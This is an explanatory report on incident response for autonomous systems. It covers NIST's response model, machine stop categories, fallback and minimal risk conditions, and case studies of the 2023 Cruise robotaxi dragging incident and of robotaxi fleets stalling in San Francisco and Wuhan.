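# Incident response for autonomous systems

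## What an incident response plan is and what autonomy changes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, many warehouse robots and AI agents (programs built on language models that use software tools to complete tasks). Incident response is the work a system's operators do when it causes harm, acts in a way they did not intend or falls under someone else's control. They limit the damage, look for the cause, fix it and decide when the system may run again. An incident response plan specifies in advance who will do this work, what authority each person has and which steps they will take.

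Incident response developed around office computers. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), one of its standard references, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes the plan as the roadmap for an organisation's ability to respond. The plan sits under a policy, which sets rules such as which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Under the plan are procedures and playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for particular situations.

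### The NIST response cycle

The 2012 edition of NIST's guidance described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed improvements back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues say they dropped this model because incidents have changed. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months, so waiting until recovery ends to apply the lessons is too late.

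NIST (2025) announced the finished replacement, Revision 3, on 3 April 2025. It organises incident response under six functions from the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, knowing one's equipment and risks, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from all six can feed into a category called Improvement at any time, including during an incident. Each phase of the old model maps onto one or more of these functions, and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

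The work runs in roughly the same order under either model. During preparation, the organization keeps inventories of equipment and software, collects logs, tests backups, rehearses, and agrees with outside suppliers on what they may do without asking. During detection, it monitors for unusual activity and decides whether to declare an incident, using criteria written in advance. During analysis, responders reconstruct the sequence of events, look for the root cause and check how far the incident has spread. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave the incident running on machines nobody examined. They also advise prioritizing incidents by severity and the chance of recovery rather than by order of arrival.

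Containment stops an incident from doing further harm before anyone has found or fixed its cause. Responders should decide how long each measure will last, because some are emergency workarounds that must be removed within hours and others are permanent fixes. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue in a walled-off copy of the system to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues caution that delaying containment can let the intruder reach other systems.

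In the next phase, which NIST calls eradication, staff remove the cause by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts, and closing the weakness that let the incident happen. In recovery, they check that backups are clean before using them, check the restored system before putting it back to work, and watch it afterwards. In the learning phase, they write an account of what happened and what the response got wrong. For an autonomous system, the critical part of recovery is the return to service, which means the decision to let a contained system work again and the evidence for that decision.

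### Three kinds of incident

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US federal law. It covers events that endanger information or an information system "without lawful authority", and violations of law or security policy. A robotaxi that hits someone because its software misread the road would mostly fall outside this definition. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, defines an incident more broadly, as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, intentionally or not. In a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, In-Q-Tel found that 95% involved no attacker. Media reports are a skewed sample, since a crash is easier to see than an intrusion, and the analysis predates today's AI agents,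 but a plan that covered only attacks would have missed most of those cases.

A plan for autonomous systems therefore has to cover three kinds of incident:

- A **safety failure** is an incident in which the system causes or nearly causes harm with no attacker involved. The Cruise robotaxi that moved after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 is an example.
- **Unexpected behaviour** is an action outside what the operator intended or predicted, whether or not it has yet done harm. A delivery robot that starts taking a short cut through a car park, on a route nobody gave it, would count.
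- A **security compromise** is an incident in which someone unauthorised gains control of the system, its data or its instructions, as when an intruder with a stolen password changes what a factory robot builds.

### Why early responders often cannot tell which kind they face

These definitions depend on the cause, which people don't know in the first hour. According to a 2022 NIST framework for operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), attacks on such equipment are rare, ordinary malfunctions are common, and both usually start with similar symptoms. An organisation that treats every fault as a possible attack will wear out its response team with false alarms, while one that treats every fault as routine maintenance will miss the early stages of a real attack. The framework recommends a middle course, in which technical staff escalate as the evidence builds.

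*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a NIST draft (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), works through such a case on a laboratory production line with a conveyor and a robot that assembles blocks. In the scenario, the line belongs to a factory that runs unstaffed for most of the day. An intruder with stolen credentials waits until everyone has left, then changes one setting so that the line tries to build a product that doesn't match the parts an operator has loaded. The line rejects the parts, and they pile up on the floor.

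The operator finds the pile, assumes it was their own mistake, resets the line and restarts it. The same thing happens the next day. Camera footage shows the operator touching the control panel at 4:45 am, and management wrongly writes the operator up for repeated mistakes. On the third day, a different operator finds the same pile, and the factory begins treating it as a reliability problem. On the fourth day, security analysts search their alerts and see nothing obviously suspicious, because the intruder altered no program code and used only software already installed on an engineer's workstation. An engineer and an operator finally stay through the unstaffed shift with a new alarm set on the conveyor's controller. When it sounds, the operator disconnects the line from the rest of the network.

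That was a scripted exercise, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are. But engineers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia made much the same mistake in 2017. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), they investigated a June outage as a mechanical and engineering problem, concluded it was a malfunction and restarted the plant without a cybersecurity investigation. The attackers still had access, and in August they disrupted six controllers, up from one in June. Each outage lasted about a week. The malware targeted the equipment that lets a plant shut down safely, and Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second outage, told CyberScoop that he was thinking about an explosion when he got the call. On the evening of the August shutdown, control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor,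 E&E News reported.

A responder who cannot yet tell which of the three kinds of incident is under way needs first steps that do no harm in any of them. Restarting the machine may be harmless after a glitch, but it lets an intruder keep operating and can erase evidence held in memory. Wiping and reinstalling the software makes sense against malware but destroys the record of a safety failure. Letting the machine run in order to watch an intruder cannot be justified if the problem turns out to be a braking fault near people.

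The advice that still applies is to bring the machine to a state in which it cannot hurt anyone, keep its computers on, copy the logs, and cut only the outside connections that the safe state does not depend on. Powell and colleagues use "shut down" in nearly this sense, to mean that the conveyor stops moving but all the computing equipment keeps its power.

### What autonomy changes

An autonomous system can keep choosing actions while people investigate what went wrong, whereas an office server mostly waits for requests. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated.

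The time available to respond to an incident varies widely between systems. In the sample table of duties in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and both consult the legal department. That may work for a chatbot. A car in traffic leaves no time to consult anyone, so its operator has to decide in advance what to do and either build that decision into the vehicle or give one person on shift the authority to act alone.

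The system's assessment of its own condition may also be wrong. If its software misinterprets a collision, it will choose its next movement based on that error and repeat the error in its status report. Damage can also disable the sensors that would have detected it. A plan that relies on the system to report its own failures can therefore miss the worst ones, so operators need an independent check, such as a separate monitor, a camera or a person on the spot.

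A flaw in driving software, unlike a worn brake pad, is present in every car that runs the same version, and the same weather or roadworks can trigger it in many of them within minutes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables many machines at the same time. Attackers can also exploit this uniformity. Nelson and colleagues' examples of incidents include a compromised vendor whose software then goes out to customers. The operator therefore has to consider early whether to contain one machine or order a stand-down, a deliberate pause of all or part of the fleet.

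Systems built on language models also make evidence harder to gather. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) points out that AI systems break three assumptions behind ordinary response plans: that systems behave predictably, that a patch can fix faults, and that incidents leave traces in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record prompts, the model's calls to software tools and the sources it retrieved. Without those records, it can be hard to prove afterwards what the system did or how someone manipulated it.

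### Why disconnecting a machine is different from disconnecting a laptop

Office security teams routinely cut a suspect laptop off from the network because its owner loses an afternoon's work, but the files stay where they are and nobody gets hurt. The Coalition for Secure AI lists similar containment steps for AI systems: disable the system's tools, return to an earlier model, isolate the system, limit the rate of requests, and put a person in the loop. Each step is based on the assumption that a system is harmless when it stops acting.

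A moving machine has momentum and often a load, and when it stops, it may block space that other people need. OT Security Notes (2026), a guide to industrial control systems, warns that the standard steps for office computers (isolating, reinstalling and restoring from backup) can cause serious harm in these systems, because disconnecting a controller or rebooting a control system may create a hazard.

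A usable plan also specifies what "disconnecting" means, because cutting the data link, halting the software and cutting power to the motors have different consequences. On Powell and colleagues' production line, the response plan authorised the operator to shut the unit down, but the team decided this was unnecessary. They cut the network link instead and ran the line from its local control panels. Cutting the network link to a driverless car could cut off the only person able to help it when it gets stuck.

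The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power to the motors at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop, because each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A heavy machine without brakes may keep coasting, and Schneider Electric warns in its drive documentation that people who enter the area during the coast-down risk death or serious injury. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered until they have brought the machine to rest, which keeps a robot arm on its path, and then the power is cut. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut a machine down in the event of danger, but category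 2 may not.

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that a risk assessment determines which stop category a machine needs. The gentler stop relies on a working controller, but in an incident the controller may have failed or be under an intruder's control, so responders may have to accept a rougher stop. Universal Robots accordingly uses category 0 when there is a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system.

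Some machines cannot stop safely until they have reached the right place. A system that can safely stop when it fails is called fail-safe. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were fail-safe. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) recounts that when attackers tried to reprogram them, a check on the code failed and the system shut the process down safely. The shutdown prompted the investigation that found the malware. A system that must keep working through a fault, such as an aircraft in flight, is called fail-operational. Cars fall in between. A car moving at walking pace on a private site can halt immediately, but one in the middle lane of a motorway needs its steering, its brakes and some view of the road for a while longer.

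### How automated vehicles stop: four terms

Much of the vocabulary for automated vehicles comes from J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International. It starts from the operational design domain, or operating domain, which ACT Research quotes as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function". In practice, these are certain roads, places, weather and times of day. The domain limits what a developer has to prove safe, but *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* notes that this limit holds only if the vehicle has some way of staying inside the domain.

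Fallback is what the system does by itself when it can no longer carry out its task safely, because something has broken or it is leaving its operating domain. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* stresses that driving and fallback are separate abilities, and that a system may have only the first. This distinction separates SAE's automation level 3, where a human driver must be ready to take over, from level 4, where the vehicle has to manage its own fallback.

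Fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Where and how the vehicle stops depends on the circumstances. In the examples from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop where it is.

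The term "minimal risk condition" suggests more safety than its definition guarantees. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), asked whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition. He accepts that it can if its driveshaft has snapped or a blizzard has blocked the road, because no driver could have done better. Suppose instead that the car has hit a deer and lost critical sensors. The shoulder may be clear and the rest of the car in working order, but the software cannot detect whether the way there is free. Stopping in the lane may be the best this system can do, but it is still worse than what the car and the road would have allowed.

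Smith distinguishes the "attainable" condition, which the damaged system can reach, from the "expected" condition, which a working system could have reached in the same car on the same road. Falling short of the expected condition counts as a failure, though perhaps a forgivable one. Without this minimum standard, he argues, the definition would be circular, because a car that can only stop in its lane would always achieve its minimal risk condition and so qualify as level 4. He concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the car is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction is still useful for incident response, because a report that the vehicle reached a minimal risk condition can be true even when the car is blocking an ambulance.

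In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a machine's requests for help or advise it, without continuously driving it. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes it as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023) also excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under these definitions, an assistant can help a stuck car continue its trip but is not responsible for stopping it in an emergency. A company that relies on assistants to stop a car in an emergency is using them for a different function, and has to provide the controls, data link and staff for it.

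### Five questions for every case

Incidents as different as a drone crash and a hijacked conveyor can be compared by asking the same questions about each: what detected the incident, who could stop the system, what problems stopping it caused, what evidence was kept, and what allowed the system to return to service.

For Powell and colleagues' production line, all the questions have answers. People noticed the trouble days before any alarm did. The operator could isolate the line from a panel on site. Isolating it lost almost no production, because the local controls kept working. It also helped a good deal that the line is bolted to a factory floor, where it is in nobody's way. Recordings of remote sessions showed the stolen account changing the conveyor's settings. Before returning to normal running, engineers reinstalled the engineering software, restored the controller's program from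 a backup in storage that prevents alteration, and put a password on the controller.

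## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved after hitting a pedestrian

Cruise was a robotaxi company, founded in San Francisco in 2013 and mostly owned by General Motors (GM). It began running driverless taxis in the city in 2021 and charging for rides in 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

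The case is unusually well documented. Dan Luu, whose notes transcribe many of the internal messages, remarks that technology companies hardly ever publish an investigation this detailed. The main source is a pair of reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, about the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, about the technical causes. Cruise paid for both reports and, according to its announcement, hired the firms after California had suspended its permits.

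Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and Cruise blacked out much of the technical detail before publication. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best light available. That caution matters more for who knew what than for the crash itself, which the car's cameras and sensors recorded.

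### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car, with no one inside, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan in the lane to its left. Both pulled away on green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. As she crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of its path by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

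The Cruise car was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software only checked whether either of them would enter the car's own path. It made no allowance for one hitting the other. The rest took less than 12 seconds. Exponent timed each event from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

| Seconds | Event |
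|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again with her underneath. |
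| 3.8 | The traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her only if it had braked the instant she landed in its lane. A human driver needs more than a second to react and would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be the advantage of a computer driver, and this one took about half a second to brake. He adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but this car accelerated. If it had slowed down, it would have had more time when she fell in front of it.

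There is no such dispute about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why the fallback did the damage

Exponent found no broken sensor, failed computer or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car responded to a frontal collision with the manoeuvre Cruise had designed for a side collision.

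Cruise's collision system estimated how serious each collision was, based partly on the type of object and where it had hit the car, then chose how to stop. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, it was supposed to make a milder "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic.

The system used the woman's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, most of her body was hidden from the lidars, the laser sensors that supplied this tracking. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car.

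Even after a side collision, the car would not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a proper stopping place, and the car started moving to find one.

Exponent rejected the explanation that the car drove on because it had failed to recognise a person. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but when choosing how to respond to a collision, it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's design therefore allowed a car to hit a possible person with its side and then drive towards the kerb without anyone's approval. Koopman objects to that rule as well as to the sensing error. Sensors and maps will sometimes be wrong, and the rule allowed the car to move when they were.

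The manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended sooner because the woman's legs were interfering with a wheel. According to the timeline in Luu's notes, the car's systems attributed the uneven wheel speeds to a failed sensor, and the car stopped because of that supposed fault. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

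### Why remote assistance could not prevent it

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, several hundred miles away. They did not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Koopman (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that they intervened only when a car requested help. This car requested help but started to pull over without waiting for a reply.

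Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second clip of the collision to Arizona. Koopman estimates that the assistants had slightly delayed live video and sound within five seconds. By then the car had been moving again for about three seconds, and the wheel mismatch triggered a stop less than a second later. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before the assistants connected, but the company later told regulators that they were connected when it moved. On either account, they had no realistic chance to intervene.

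More remote assistants or a faster connection would not have helped much, since the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. A person could have prevented the dragging only if the car had been programmed to stay stopped until someone responded.

### Six hours to find out

At 9:31 pm a bystander called emergency dispatchers. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them, although the remote assistants had seen the collision. Responders at the scene spoke to the assistants through the car and told them several times to keep it still. At 9:40 firefighters used heavy rescue tools to get the woman out.

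Nine minutes later, Cruise's incident response team rated the crash "Sev-1", the level for minor collisions. The team opened an online "war room" with about 20 people.

Nobody has properly explained that rating. Koopman traces it to Quinn Emanuel's statement that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision". But the meeting note behind that statement, as Luu transcribes it, reads only "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." This could just as well mean that the car's software classified the crash as minor. If so, the misjudgement that set the car moving may also have slowed the people who were meant to respond. In either case, the severity rating for a crash with a person should come from someone who has spoken to people at the scene. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise talked even to the remote assistants involved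 until weeks later.

Another group of contractors reached the scene at 10:17 pm and found more evidence. One of them took over 100 photographs and videos. He saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures went into the incident database at 2:23 am, and staff began opening the database at 5:11.

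At 11:31 pm, two hours after the crash, Cruise raised the incident's rating to "Sev-0", its highest level, used for major incidents with moderate to major injury or death. It paged up to 200 more employees. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, joined the response shortly before midnight.

Cruise had a playbook for a Sev-0 incident. It set out the roles of an incident commander, the crisis team and senior leaders, and divided the work into phases, from mobilising people and stabilising the scene to recovery in the following weeks. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and the lawyers thought other facts supported this. A playbook that people drop during the first serious incident has probably never been rehearsed realistically, and Koopman notes that the reports mention no practice drills.

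Staff in the war room turned to the news coverage instead. Early stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, as did a statement from the San Francisco Fire Department. Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its executives wanted that known. The vice-president for global government affairs wrote, "We are under siege." A meeting at 12:15 am, with more than 140 people invited, was largely about how to rebut the coverage, which kept staff focused on the part of the crash they already understood.

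A full 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 am. Nobody knew, because the system notified staff only after it had processed all the data from the car, at 6:28 am.

Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, was the first to find that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian. The government affairs team had asked him for a short clip to show officials, and he also looked at the data held by remote assistance. At 3:45 am, six and a quarter hours after the crash, he posted in the war room channel that the car had stopped almost level with the Nissan and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time. "I believe so," Wood answered. Two people told Quinn Emanuel they remembered talk of the dragging in the war room, and one of them placed it before 4 am, but neither could say who had been talking.

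### Which handoff failed

People working for Cruise had seen the evidence long before Wood's message. According to notes from a later internal review, one remote assistant described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other never replied. The photographs from the scene are stronger evidence than the accounts.

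The contractors in Arizona and on the street did not tell the incident team in San Francisco that night that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian. Wood learned of the movement by going through data himself. Neither report explains why nobody passed the information on. Koopman recommends that the response plan cover these handoffs by specifying what remote assistants must tell the incident team, requiring a log of what they said, and giving injuries special prominence.

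Wood's finding then reached Cruise's leaders fairly quickly. It came up at a crisis meeting at 6:00 am, West messaged Vogt and five other senior leaders about it at 6:25, and the leadership team discussed it at 6:45.

News of the dragging did not reliably reach the people who were about to brief the authorities. The chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that he went into a meeting with regulators that morning without knowing about it. The vice-president for global government affairs said the same of herself, although the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting includes her name. That afternoon, two of the four employees who met city officials saw the full video for the first time during the meeting, and one of them compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

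More than 200 people passed through the war room. Posting a fact in a channel of that size does not make anyone responsible for acting on it. Quinn Emanuel found there had been "no captain of the ship" and recommended a small crisis team, drawn from several departments, with the authority to establish the facts and make sure that anyone speaking for the company knows them. It said the team should stay in place until the crisis is over. Vogt and West closed the war room less than 24 hours after the crash. Some employees proposed a smaller group to continue the work, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set it up.

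### The decision not to ground the fleet

At 12:40 pm on 3 October, engineers showed the leadership team a chart of the car's movements and confirmed that it had dragged the woman. The engineering and safety teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix to help its cars detect people very close to or underneath them.

Vogt and West decided against a shutdown because they considered the data insufficient to justify one, given the overall driving and safety record of Cruise's cars. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event, an "edge case". He had some grounds for this, since it was by Cruise's count the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles, and the sequence of events was odd.

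Koopman answers that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe enough. Serious harm on the roads is always rare per mile, which is why people commonly count deaths per 100 million miles. Five million miles is a short distance by that standard. He thinks a stand-down should be a "reflexive response" to a high-profile loss, because it focuses the company on finding the cause and shows the public that safety comes first.

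Vogt's argument is also doubtful because how often a pedestrian lands in front of a robotaxi has little bearing on what the next car will do when it happens. The rule that allowed a car to move off after a side collision was part of the design, not a defect in one vehicle. Instead of grounding the fleet, Cruise could have looked into disabling the pullover after collisions with anything other than a vehicle, though the reports do not say how quickly it could have done so safely.

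Cruise took the risk of keeping its fleet running for another three weeks. When it paused its driverless service, it said that no new road incident had prompted the decision, so the delay seems not to have hurt anyone else. But it left the company exposed when regulators discovered what Cruise had known on the first day.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash and held four briefings the next day. In each, Wood was to play the full video and his colleagues would then wait for questions, an approach they described with the phrase "video speaks for itself".

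While preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team wrote an explanation for it to use if anyone asked. Their notes, which Luu transcribes, also included the line "We have not identified a fault in AV response".

Nobody at NHTSA asked whether the car had moved after the impact. Wood was presenting from home on a bad connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone remarked that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible response. Accounts differ on whether Wood or a regulator said this first, but no one from Cruise pointed out that the car had done it.

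The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, got a similar briefing an hour later. Its officials do not believe they saw the full video. Most of the Cruise employees present believe the officials did see it, though with glitches, and an examination of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. Some attendees remembered Wood saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel concluded that no one would have understood from this phrase that a person was trapped under the car. Afterwards the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved".

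The video played properly only once that day, for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They noticed that the car moved after hitting the pedestrian, asked for replays and questioned Cruise about it.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned the first report, due within a day, to a paralegal who had not heard about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved his draft, which did not mention it. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there were any updates and whether there was news of the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered everything and reported that nothing had changed. Cruise did not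 describe the dragging until its 30-day report, in early November, after GM had pressed for it.

For hours after Cruise's leadership team had discussed the dragging, its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after the impact. The leadership team had considered correcting the public statement but decided that doing so would damage the company's credibility.

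Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The company sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon and answered the city's questions about the dragging, which suggests it was not trying to hide it. But employees reported hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers' conclusion also rests mainly on the memories and messages of the people whose conduct was in question.

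In practice, Cruise's intent matters less than how it briefed the regulator. A briefing that depends on the regulator to spot the worst fact will fail if the connection drops or someone looks away. Cruise should have begun by saying plainly that its car had moved after the collision and dragged the woman. After seeing the video fail, it should have called back the same day. In such cases, Koopman suggests telling people at once that what they have heard needs correcting, then giving them everything as soon as possible.

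### What it cost

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, giving two reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the department said it had learned of from another agency. To get the permits back, Cruise would have to supply a root-cause analysis, show that it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start.

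Three days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. On 2 November it recalled 950 automated driving systems to install an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Vogt resigned. According to Axios's *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. The injured woman survived. Koopman cites press reports of a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

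The official penalties were small by comparison. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission appears to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

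Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to disclose hurt the company more than the crash did. That is plausible for the suspension, since the DMV cited the omission directly. The claim is harder to support for the end of the business, because GM gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons.

### Should a car wait for a person before moving?

Koopman's most widely applicable lesson is that a car should not move by itself after a collision that may have injured someone. He wants it to wait until a person has looked at the situation and everyone nearby has been located, including anyone who might be under the car.

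Cruise had reasons to want its cars to pull over immediately after a collision. By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and obstructing incident scenes. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the immediate pullover in response to such complaints, although the redacted report gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. The pressure was legitimate, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance, and many collisions are minor.

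On 2 October, though, waiting would have had almost no downside. The car was already in the outermost lane, so moving would have achieved little, and the assistants were connected within seconds. A rule requiring the car to wait could also be fairly narrow. Cruise's software already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the car could have stayed put after hitting any such object and still pulled over after a minor collision with another car. Even that exception carries a risk, because a crash between vehicles can leave a motorcyclist or a passenger lying in the road.

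Relying on a remote assistant also has limits, because the view from the car may not show what is underneath it. That night, the woman's legs were visible from the side, but most of her body was not. An assistant who sees an empty road ahead could approve the movement the rule is meant to prevent. If the assistant cannot account for the person who was hit, the car has to stay where it is until someone at the scene has looked. Emergency responders gave Cruise the same instruction about eight minutes after the crash.

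Koopman would go further and keep a safety driver in the car while the technology is still immature. A driver would probably have prevented the dragging and could have cleared many of the blocked streets, so this removes most of the conflict between the two aims. With safety drivers, though, Cruise could not have offered the driverless service it was trying to sell.

For a company that runs cars without drivers, the downside of waiting depends on how quickly an assistant responds. The delay is a matter of seconds when one car stops and an assistant is free, but it is much longer if the data link is down or many cars need help at once.

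## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals, and cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sent requests for help faster than its remote assistants could answer them. In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, about 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped where they were, some on elevated expressways. The fleet appears to have lost its data link.

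These cars failed by staying still, unlike the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Stopping when the situation is unclear is a sensible rule for one car, but here a large part of a fleet followed it on the same evening.

### San Francisco: a power cut and a queue

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city. The utility said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported.

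Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo posted on its blog three days later. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the intersection until it gets an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the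 cars or return them to the depot. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the surge came two hours after the outage had peaked.

During the 2025 San Francisco blackout, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

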